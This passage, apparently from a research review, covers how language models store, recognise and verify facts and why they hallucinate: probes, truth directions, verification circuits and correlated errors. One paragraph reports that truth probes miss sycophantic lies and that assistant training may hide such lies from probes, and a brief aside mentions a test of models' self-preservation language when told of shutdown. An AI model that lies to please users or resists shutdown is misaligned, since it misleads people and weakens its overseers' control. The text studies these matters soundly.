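With two phrasings of the right answer and three wrong answers, there are six right-wrong pairs. If the right answer scores higher in five of them, $K$ is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The researchers measured external knowledge by scoring answers using only the model's output probabilities. They tried the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. They measured internal knowledge by scoring answers with a linear probe on the model's vectors for the question and answer. The model has hidden knowledge if the internal method ranks answers better than every external method.

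The tests covered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. The internal score was higher in all three models, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

For 56% of questions, the model never gave the right answer in 1,000 samples, so the researchers added it to the list of candidates. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one. Random ranking would do this as often only if the model had given about five different wrong answers to each question that needed an added answer, and 1,000 samples probably produced more.

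Using the probe to choose among sampled answers improved accuracy by a relative 12% over taking the model's most likely answer. Accuracy could have improved by a further 40% if the model had generated the correct answers that the probe could identify.

These results show that the vectors contain information that the model does not use well in its output. It is less clear that the model "knows" the answers in a stronger sense. The probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds, so it relied on labels that the model did not have. The study also compared the probe with only three external methods, whereas the definition requires it to beat all possible ones. Finally, the probe can only score the candidate answers it is given, so it cannot recover one that is not among them.

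### True and false statements

The third signal concerns statements the model reads, whether or not it is about to answer a question. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that true and false statements tend to lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary in the vectors of large enough models. One simple way to find the direction between them is to average each group and subtract:

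$$d = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

A new statement with vector $h$ then gets the score $h \cdot d$, and a high score means "true". Marks and Tegmark call this mass-mean probing. They also report causal evidence for the direction, and found that a direction computed from one kind of statement often worked on another.

Such a probe might only pick up words that are common in true statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this with classifiers that were given the wording but none of the model's vectors. They performed close to chance on most of the original datasets. A wording-only classifier trained on statements about cities was right only 35% of the time on negated versions, so wording is a poor explanation for probes that do transfer.

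The mass-mean probe did worse when it learned from statements that one number is larger than another and then judged statements that one number is smaller. It was right 7% of the time on Llama-2-13B and 55% on the larger Llama-2-70B. The wording-only classifier got every case wrong. A method that learned to call a statement true when it began with a big number would also get every case wrong, because that rule gives the wrong answer when "larger" becomes "smaller". The probe's direction in Llama-2-13B may have tracked something similar instead of truth.

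Negation causes a similar reversal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple positive statements at each layer. Probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they classified true statements as false and false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

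One explanation is that the early layers mainly represent whether two things belong together. "Paris" and "France" match in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so a probe that detects the match classifies both as true. The model would combine the match with the word "not" only in later layers. Even accuracy near 100% on one kind of statement is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects whether statements are true.

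More varied tests suggest that there are both general and narrower directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared five kinds of truth with several kinds of dishonesty in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked on the other four and on some earlier tests of honesty, but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so a shared direction exists, but a developer would need examples of each kind to find it. That probe might still miss a new kind of lie.

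The probes' failure on sycophantic lies seems to come partly from later training. Probes transferred much better between sycophantic lies and the other kinds in base models, which have had only pretraining, than in chat models. Training a model to be a helpful assistant may therefore make some lies harder for truth probes to detect.

### How a truth direction could form

Next-token training never labels a sentence as true or false, so it is not obvious why a model would separate the two. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. A model that registers the first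 claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

Their direct evidence for the hypothesis is modest. In about 2,900 news articles, annotators had marked 2.1% of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. But annotations of this type record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a meeting did not take place also counts as "false". Such events could cluster in articles that contain no errors.

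To see whether co-occurrence would be enough, the researchers built a small artificial world. Each text has the form $x\;y\;x'\;y'$, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. When there are many possible attributes, a model that works out from the first pair which kind of text it is reading can reduce its average loss on the last token by

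$$-\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is one bit when half of the texts are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

A transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layer can make use of this. Let $e$ stand for a token's vector as input and $u$ for its vector as output, and let $g(x)$ be the correct attribute of $x$. In the trained model, the value matrix $W$ does roughly the following:

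$$W e_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad W e_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

Suppose all four coefficients are 1. "France" contributes minus the input vector for France plus the output vector for Paris. "Paris" contributes the input vector for France minus the output vector for Paris. If a head attends equally to both, the two contributions sum to zero. With "France, Rome", the sum contains vectors for France, Paris, Italy and Rome, and none of them cancel.

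The residual stream is therefore shorter after a true pair than after a false one. When the model rescales the stream to a fixed length, everything else in it ends up larger after a true pair. At "Churchill", this includes the recalled attribute "British", so the model becomes more confident in the memorised answer. After a false pair, the leftover "Paris" scores as high as "British", and the model spreads its probability more widely. The researchers proved that this model needs the rescaling step, because without it no flat boundary separates true from false pairs at $y$.

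The signal appeared late in training. When 99% of the texts were true and the model's attention and embeddings were also trained, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could not separate true from false pairs until after about 7,500. When every text was true, no separation appeared. Small transformers with MLP layers, trained on pairs of ordinary English sentences, also memorised the facts first and developed the separation later.

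Ravfogel and colleagues also tested some of these predictions in Llama-3-8B. The probability of the correct answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average true and false vectors at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even when the preceding sentences were false. This fits the hypothesis, but the researchers doubt that a large model uses the same cancellation and present theirs as one possible mechanism among several.

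In the one-layer model, the cancellation depends on whether a statement matches the association the model has memorised, so "true" means that the attribute is the one that most often follows the subject in the training data. If most training texts named Sydney as the capital of Australia, "Australia, Sydney" would cancel and "Australia, Canberra" would not, so a probe trained on other facts would probably label the correct statement false.

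## How does verifying a claim differ from retrieving it, and can a transformer do it?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a treaty was signed in 1951 and supplies a page from an encyclopedia. To retrieve, the model only has to find a sentence or a memory that bears on the question. To verify the claim, it needs four things:

1. a candidate claim, here that the treaty dates from 1951
2. evidence that comes at least partly from somewhere other than the process that produced the claim
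3. a comparison between the two that could go either way
4. an outcome that controls whether the model accepts the claim.

An attention score also comes from a comparison, but it measures only relevance. A sentence that dates the treaty to 1951 and one that dates it to 1952 may get the same score, and neither score shows whether the date is correct. The comparison doesn't have to use independent evidence either, since the query and the key may come from residual streams that already contain the same mistake.

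Evidence can be more or less independent of the claim it is used to check. If the model wrote "1951" from memory and the user asks whether that is right, its answer depends on the same weights, so the association that caused an error can also cause the model to confirm it. An encyclopedia page is better evidence, unless the model copied the date from that page.

### From matching to checking

Whether a transformer can verify a claim depends on what its layers can compute together. Even if attention only matches patterns, the whole network may be able to do more, just as a calculator can do long division although each of its logic gates only combines two bits.

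*Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (2023) proves that one attention head, with an MLP before and after it, can compare items in a sequence to detect whether one has a matching partner elsewhere in the sequence. Detecting matching triples is much harder, because a single layer can do it only if its number of heads or the size of its vectors grows polynomially with the length of the sequence. The paper conjectures that adding layers does not solve this efficiently in general. Transformers can solve easier versions, such as those with assumptions about where the matching items are.

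A model can do more if it writes out intermediate steps. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers without such steps place them in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that if the number of steps can grow polynomially with input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Checking a long multiplication or comparing a date with a record is well within P.

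So the argument from pattern matching fails. But these theorems show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. They also assume that the evidence is available. No amount of computation will establish the date of a treaty if neither the prompt nor the weights contain it.

### Circuits that check answers

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) found part of a checking mechanism in a trained model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on CountDown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The model writes one attempt after another and labels each "(not 28)" or "(this works)". It is checking a candidate, the result of the attempt, against evidence, the target in the prompt, and the label determines whether it keeps searching.

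The comparison depends on attention. When the model reached the right number, 33 of its 576 heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target in the prompt. These heads activate MLP neurons in later layers that promote words such as "success". When Lee and colleagues switched off just three of the heads, all in layer 17, on puzzles the model had solved, the model almost always labelled the correct solution as wrong and kept searching indefinitely.

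The three heads are necessary for the check in this model, but they are not the whole mechanism, and turning off other small sets of heads could also disable it. In a larger, general-purpose reasoning model, similar interventions mostly just delayed the check. The model first rejected a correct solution, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it. Lee and colleagues call this context-based verification because the prompt contains the number to check against. They only speculate that a similar mechanism supports "prior-based" verification, which relies on general knowledge, as most factual questions do when no document is provided.

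A circuit can also compare the wrong things. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) gave four small models worked solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" and asked whether they were valid. Each test pair contained one solution with an error and one without, and the models judged 59–99% of the pairs correctly. They relied on "consistency heads", which attend strongly from the digits of the final answer to the digits of the sum when the two agree.

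This check fails if the same error appears twice. In "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", the digits agree, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B usually classified the solution as valid. Its accuracy on such pairs was 12%, versus about 60% on the original pairs. The heads were comparing two parts of the same solution, and agreement between them is not evidence that either is right.

The model did have better evidence, since all four models always got the sum right when they had to complete it themselves. But a probe could read the right sum only in Qwen's higher layers, after the consistency heads in the lower and middle layers had made their comparison. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added the vector from layer 22 to the residual stream at layer 1, accuracy on the repeated errors improved by around 81%. These models have fewer than 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may not have this weakness. A model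 that writes "5 + 8 = 13" before judging the solution also avoids the problem, because every layer can then attend to the 13.

Even if a model's internal judgement is sound, the model must still express it in its output. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) examined five open models on tasks such as judging grammar, sentence similarity, and whether one sentence follows from another. In one case, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

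Feldhus and colleagues traced such judgements to a shared group of components in the middle to late layers, followed by separate components for each answer format. They recorded the shared components' activity while the model gave a high rating, then inserted it into a yes-or-no prompt that would otherwise get a "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this reversed the verdict at least 99% of the time on four of the five tasks. In most other models it often failed, and in Gemma-3-27B it worked in only 0.7% of cases on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Feldhus and colleagues attribute most failures to the format-specific components, but acknowledge that the shared components may themselves encode the judgement differently for each format.

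These components do not seem to be where Qwen2.5-7B stores its facts. When Feldhus and colleagues removed them, the model could no longer give sensible ratings, but it still labelled 84.0% of a set of factual claims correctly as true or false, compared with 81.5% before. Removing the same number of random components cut this to 48.0%. Llama-3.1-8B, however, fell to 47.5% without its judging components. So a model may use different components to judge sentences and factual claims, and the overlap varies between models.

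A check can also run without affecting the answer. Reasoning models often reconsider an answer after reaching it, and *First Try Matters* (2025) found that more than 90% of these reflections on mathematics problems left the answer unchanged. Usually, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. These figures partly reflect how few errors there were to fix, since a correct answer should be left unchanged. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) looked at failures directly and found that checking after the answer fixed only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, in each case by correcting only the formatting.

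### Recognising a fact before recalling it

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) traced how a model learns to check a remembered fact, which none of the experiments above did. It compared questions like "What is the capital of France?", which test generation, with questions like "Is Paris the capital of France?", which test what it calls verification. A model that is better at the second kind has a generation-verification gap. In the stricter sense of verification used above, answering the second question is closer to recognition, because the evidence comes from the same weights that would generate the answer. People have a similar gap when they recognise a name that they could not recall.

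This kind of gap has a different origin from the one in computer science, where checking a solution to a logic puzzle is easy and finding one seems to be hard. Davidson and colleagues write that finding is "provably harder" for many problems. This claim is too strong for the usual examples. As *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) points out, it depends on P differing from NP, which nobody has proved.

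For a fact with subject $x$, relation $r$ and correct answer $y^*$, Davidson and colleagues define generation utility as the average probability that the model gives the right answer:

$$U_G = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^* \mid x, r)\big]$$

Verification utility combines accepting right answers with rejecting wrong ones. If users propose a wrong answer $\tilde{y}$ with probability $\alpha$, then

$$U_V = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\alpha)\,P(\text{yes} \mid x, r, y^*) + \alpha\,P(\text{no} \mid x, r, \tilde{y})\big]$$

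A model that always says yes gets $U_V = 0.9$ when $\alpha = 0.1$, without knowing anything. Davidson and colleagues therefore also define a corrected version, which subtracts the score of the best constant reply:

$$U_V' = U_V - \max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$$

The result also depends on which wrong answers are used, since "Banana" is easier to reject than "London" as the capital of France. In a second version of the measure, the wrong answers come from the model itself and $\alpha$ is the model's error rate, $1 - U_G$. That version suits a system that generates several answers and keeps the one it rates highest.

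Nobody outside the large developers knows how often a commercial model saw a given fact in training, so the researchers invented 150 facts. One was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten sentences expressing each fact and trained two models from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion. This training used only the sentences, not the test questions.

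All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. At some points in training, verification was well above chance while generation was still near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, although it never fully closed in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss did not show when the gap opened or closed. Accuracy on control questions, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, stayed close to its level before training, so the models had not simply started to approve any claim that contained the new names.

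Davidson and colleagues suggest that verification is easier because the model only has to choose between two replies, whereas generation requires it to produce a whole name token by token. This fits the view that recall is a sum of contributions to the logits. A weak link between the drug and the disease could be enough to decide between "True" and "False" even if it is too weak to raise "Hoibalbali" above every other name.

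Next, the researchers continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models soon lost most of their ability to generate the invented facts. Their ability to verify those facts declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point, especially in the larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts.

In the third phase, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence, so that a different drug cured the disease. The models switched to naming the new drug and practically stopped naming the old one, but when asked about each drug separately, they accepted both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. No training sentence said that the old answer was wrong, and real updates often leave this out too, as when an article about a company's new chief executive does not mention the previous one. The models' acceptance of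 both drugs also fits the earlier evidence that an edited model can give a new answer while still encoding the original fact.

### A disputed basketball score

To see whether commercial models behave the same way, Davidson and colleagues tested them on public records from 2002 to 2024. Closing values of the S&P 500 share index get a lot of coverage, NBA basketball scores get less, and winning lottery numbers get very little. The models could neither generate nor verify answers for the least covered records. With more coverage, verification improved first, and for the best-covered records the models could do both.

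In one example, Alice and Bob disagree about the final score of an NBA game from 2013, and Alice is right. For games from this period, GPT 5.4, an OpenAI model, gave the right score with probability 0.50. It accepted a true score with probability 0.80 and rejected a false one with probability 0.88. If Alice and Bob each ask it to check their own score, there are four possible results:

| | Rejects Bob's false score | Accepts Bob's false score |
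|---|---|---|
| Accepts Alice's true score | 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4% | 0.80 × 0.12 = 9.6% |
| Rejects Alice's true score | 0.20 × 0.88 = 17.6% | 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% |

The model accepts only the true score about 70% of the time and only the false one 2.4% of the time. It accepts both in about 10% of cases and neither in about 18%. When it accepts exactly one score, that score is true about 97% of the time.

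Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two replies are independent, so that accepting Alice's score makes the model no more or less likely to reject Bob's. This is probably not exactly right, because a model that has learned the score will tend to get both questions right, while one that hasn't may accept any score it is given. But the assumption hardly affects the main result. With success rates of 0.80 and 0.88, the model accepts only the true score in 68–80% of cases, however the replies are related. The share in which it accepts only the false score is less certain, at anywhere from 0 to 12%.

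The example also stipulates that one of the two scores is true. A user who brings a single score has less to go on. If half of all proposed scores are true, an accepted score is true with probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.12} \approx 0.87$$

If only one in ten claims is true, the share of approved claims that are true falls to about 43%. A verifier that rejects 88% of false claims can therefore still approve more false claims than true ones if most of the claims it receives are false.

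### How much of the gap is guessing?

Comparing 0.50 on generation with 0.84 on verification, the average of 0.80 and 0.88, makes the gap look larger than it is. A model that has no idea of the score will almost never generate it, but can answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time. If a model knows a share $g$ of the answers and guesses on the rest, its verification score with equal numbers of true and false claims is

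$$g + \frac{1-g}{2} = \frac{1+g}{2}$$

For the 2013 games, this gives 0.75. The actual 0.84 is higher, so guessing does not explain the whole gap there. Across all three kinds of record, however, guessing predicts the reported averages closely:

| Model | Generation | Verification | Verification expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
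| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

These averages may hide real gaps on some records, as the basketball games suggest, but they are not good evidence of a gap in general. They also weaken the finding that smaller, distilled versions of a model have wider gaps. Davidson and colleagues measured those gaps without correcting for guessing, and guessing alone gives a model that knows less a wider uncorrected gap. The experiments with invented facts are more convincing, because guessing cannot explain how a model verifies facts at above-chance rates when it can generate almost none of them.

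In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They asked about each fact in both directions, for instance where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at that club. Nearly all the models did worse in the reverse direction when they had to produce the answer. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When the models had four answers to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than the original ones, and for nine models they were easier. Guessing should help equally in both directions, so it cannot explain why the reverse questions stopped being harder. The models seem to have stored a link that they could recognise in either direction but recall more easily in one.

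Calderon and colleagues also found that reasoning before answering let models designed for it recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Davidson and colleagues found almost no benefit. Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort left its generation score at 0.45 and increased its verification score only from 0.73 to 0.75. The model accepted more true claims (0.90, up from 0.82) but rejected slightly fewer false ones (0.61, down from 0.64). GPT 5.4 mini's rejection rate for false claims fell from 0.54 to 0.43.

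The two results are compatible. Davidson and colleagues compared only low and medium effort, while Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with none, so most of the benefit may come from the first small amount of reasoning. The questions also differed, and a model can use related memories to recall the name of a band more easily than a closing share price.

Davidson and colleagues also looked for the multi-verse state in commercial models, using the weekly Billboard chart of popular songs. Models were less likely to reject a song that had held the position in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. Songs from earlier weeks misled GPT 5.4 more than songs from later weeks, as one would expect if outdated answers linger. Gemini 3 Flash was misled about equally by both. Outdated answers cannot explain this, so the model may be confusing neighbouring weeks.

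Davidson and colleagues conclude that the gap is unlikely to be fundamental to transformers and that better training data and methods could reduce it. Their experiments support this, since the same architectures closed or nearly closed the gap when a fact appeared often enough in training. Davidson and colleagues expect less of small models, which cannot store every fact and should abstain when they haven't stored the answer. GPT 5.4 nano declined most requests to generate the less covered records, but no model in the study ever declined to verify one.

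Closing the gap would make a model as good at recalling what it learned as at recognising it, but the evidence would be no more independent. In the training experiments, models learned to confirm that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari, although neither the drug nor the disease exists.

### Asking a second model

A user could look for independent evidence by asking a model from another company. This helps less than it might seem to, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues measured this by dividing how often two models were wrong together by how often that would happen if their errors were independent:

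$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(\text{both wrong})}{P(\text{first wrong}) \times P(\text{second wrong})}$$

A lift of 1 means the errors are independent. For share index values, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 both rejected a true value 2.26 times as often as expected by chance, and both accepted a false one 3.32 times as often. Joint errors were still uncommon on these well-covered records. Both models accepted the false value in 3.0% of cases, compared with about 0.9% expected from independent errors. On lottery numbers, they both accepted 40.2% of false claims.

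Some of this agreement could arise because certain questions are hard for every model. Agreement on the same wrong answer, when there are several to choose from, is more revealing. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked for the same pattern between GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. The models shared some confident errors, but there were too few questions to rule out chance.

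*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Models with shared characteristics also agreed more, but one pair with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Similar training data is a plausible cause. If two models learned the same misconception from the same web pages, each will confirm it when checking the other's answer.

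Taking a vote among models does not solve this. On the Colombian law questions, the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models outvoting the best one may explain part of the difference. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that several models shared.

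## Do factual errors come from the architecture, the training or the scoring?

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so some of the causes are probably shared. Nearly all of these models use attention, are trained to predict text, and are scored on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Researchers have blamed each of these for factual errors.

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

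### The case against attention

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) offers the boldest architectural explanation. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they argue that a transformer only relates tokens to other tokens, whereas people also rely on a lived sense of time, purpose and consequence. A transformer also has to output another token at every step, whether or not it has anything true to add. They conclude that hallucination follows from the architecture, and that additions such as search can hide it but never remove it.

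The attention formula has no term for truth, which is consistent with Ackermann and Emanuilov's premise. But a transformer can output a token without making a claim, since it can write "I don't know" or produce a special token that ends the reply. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default when it does not recognise a name, although Ackermann and Emanuilov write that a transformer has "no option" to abstain. Two of the four pressures towards fluent answers that they list, the training objective and fine-tuning, are not part of the architecture.

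Their evidence is thin. It includes seven examples from GPT-4. In one, the model credited Marie Curie with discovering nuclear fission in 1950, 16 years after her death, but several others are odd continuations of stories, not factual errors. They also tested twelve models, but measured how often each used the language of self-preservation when told about a shutdown, not factual accuracy. All twelve were transformers, so the test could not show whether another architecture would do better.

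Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that newer models are less likely to write that Aristotle learned from Galileo, but they attribute this to filters around an unchanged transformer. If they explain every improvement this way, it is hard to see what result would count against their claim.

### Facts that one layer cannot combine

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) gives a more precise argument. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of $n$ people and the professions of $n$ people, then asks for the profession of John's mother. If it contains "the mother of John is Helen" and "Helen is a doctor", the answer is "doctor". Finding this answer requires function composition, which means the model has to apply one function, "profession of", to the output of another, "mother of".

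Peng and colleagues prove that a single attention layer cannot do this reliably when $n$ is large. Each head's output at "John" is a weighted average, and the sentences about professions affect it only through the weighted sum of their values ($d$ numbers) and their total weight (one number). With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, the layer can therefore pass on at most $H(d+1)p$ bits about all the professions together.

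A full list of professions takes $n\log_2 n$ bits if each of the $n$ people can have any of $n$ professions. The heads cannot simply pick out Helen's, because they compute their queries from "John" before the layer has found out who his mother is. What they pass on would have to work for every possible mother, and it cannot if

$$H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n$$

Averaged over all possible lists and questions, the layer is then wrong with probability at least

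$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 - \frac{H(d+1)p}{n\log_2 n}\right)$$

For a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the limit is about 66,000 bits, so the theorem applies to lists of about 5,300 people or more. With 10,000 people, the layer must be wrong at least 17% of the time. The minimum error rate that the theorem guarantees never exceeds one third, however long the list is.

A second layer removes this obstacle. The first layer can copy "Helen" to the position of "John", and a head in the second can then use it to search for her profession. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar with remembered facts when it went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not hold for multiple layers, although they suspect that deeper models have a related weakness.

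The theorem also doesn't explain errors on short prompts. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave the wrong birthday for Frédéric Chopin's father, even though the prompt stated who his father was and when that man was born. A prompt with two facts is far too small for the theorem to apply.

Writing out intermediate steps helps even a single layer. Once the model has written "John's mother is Helen", its next search can start from "Helen". For long chains, such as tracing a family through many generations, Peng and colleagues prove that the number of written steps one layer needs grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$. Quadrupling the number of people, $n$, would therefore double the minimum.

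Peng and colleagues also show that, if the conjecture L ≠ NL is true, a transformer with any fixed number of layers cannot reliably solve tasks such as deciding whether a chain of links connects two points in a network. A transformer can process a prompt using working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, and the conjecture implies that this is too little for such tasks. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it. The result applies only to prompts above some unknown length, and only when the model answers in a single pass. All the tasks it covers can be solved in polynomial time, so a transformer that can write out enough steps can solve them.

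Neither result applies to a question about one fact, such as Kalai's birthday. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) adapts the proof of the single-layer limit to state-space models, which replace attention with a different mechanism, so the limit is not specific to attention.

### Models without attention

The most direct test of the architectural explanation is to replace attention and see whether the errors go away. State-space models and other recurrent models read the tokens in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. In its simplest form, the update is

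$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$$

where $h_t$ is the summary after token $t$, $x_t$ is that token's vector, and $A$ and $B$ are trained matrices. Hybrid models combine such layers with attention.

*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) compared transformers with recurrent and hybrid models on 20 tests of factual accuracy and faithfulness. The models ranged from less than 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Neither group hallucinated more overall, but they differed clearly on PopQA, which asks about little-known facts, and MemoTrap, which asks the model to complete a well-known proverb with an unusual ending. Higher scores are better on both.

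| Recurrent or hybrid model / transformer | PopQA | MemoTrap |
|---|---|---|
| FalconMamba / Falcon | 0.7 / 17.5 | 58.8 / 38.9 |
| RecurrentGemma 2B / Gemma 2 2B | 7.6 / 13.6 | 53.7 / 42.7 |
| RecurrentGemma 9B / Gemma 2 9B | 16.0 / 18.2 | 43.4 / 34.4 |

The transformers recalled more rare facts than the recurrent models, but they were also more likely to give a proverb its familiar ending when a different one was correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that recurrent models memorise less and therefore rely more on the context.

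This is plausible, but the models in each pair differ in their training as well as their architecture. FalconMamba's PopQA score is also suspiciously low, and so is the score of Jamba, a hybrid that got 0.4 while Mixtral, a transformer of similar size, got 31.9. The test requires an exact match, so some of these answers may have been marked wrong because of their form. The Gemma models are probably a fairer comparison because they come from one developer, and at the larger size the transformer led by only 2.2 points on PopQA.

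*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) avoids some of these problems by training its own models of each type, all with 8 billion parameters. The state-space models matched or beat the transformers on standard tests that give no examples in the prompt. They did worse at copying text and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

Architecture therefore seems to affect which errors a model makes. But models without attention still make factual errors, and on rare facts they seem to make more of them, so attention cannot be the general cause.

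### Is some error inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no architecture could avoid errors. They define a "ground truth function" that gives exactly one correct output for every input, and they count a model as hallucinating if its output differs from the correct one on even one input.

Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists every model in some family, including every stage of each model's training, and every possible input. It then defines the truth so that it contradicts model 0 on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on:

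| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models listed so far, so model $k$ is wrong on question $k$ and every later one, which adds up to infinitely many errors. The argument works for any list that a computer could generate, and all current language models belong to such a list.

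The proof establishes less than the paper's title suggests, because it defines the correct answers so that the models fail. It shows that no single training method can succeed for every possible set of correct answers, but not that a model must fail on the questions people actually ask. For any one computable set of correct answers, the program that computes it gets everything right.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, avoid this objection by using the halting problem, which nobody designed to defeat a model. The problem is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case, so a model that always answers "yes" or "no" must be wrong in infinitely many cases.

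However, a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still give wrong answers very rarely. Suppose users ask question 0 half the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, and so on, halving each time. A model that is wrong on question 20 and every later one gives a wrong answer only about once in a million queries. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), a reply to these proofs, makes the same point.

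A model can also abstain. Asked whether a program halts, it could run the program for an hour, answer yes if it finishes, and otherwise say "I don't know". This model would leave many questions unanswered but never make a false statement about halting. The inevitability proofs exclude such a model by counting abstention as failure. Xu and colleagues do this by allowing only one correct output for each input, and *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) does it explicitly. One of its examples asks a model to generate a grammatical sentence that it is incapable of generating, and the paper counts silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. That is a reasonable definition of failure, but declining an impossible request does not mislead anyone about the facts.

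Mohsin and colleagues also point out that the diagonal argument applies equally to transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models. The argument is therefore no reason to blame attention in particular for factual errors.

### How prediction leads to guessing

The computability proofs do not give an error rate, but Kalai and colleagues derive one for base models, which have had only pretraining. They assume that all the training text is true, so the errors cannot come from copying false statements.

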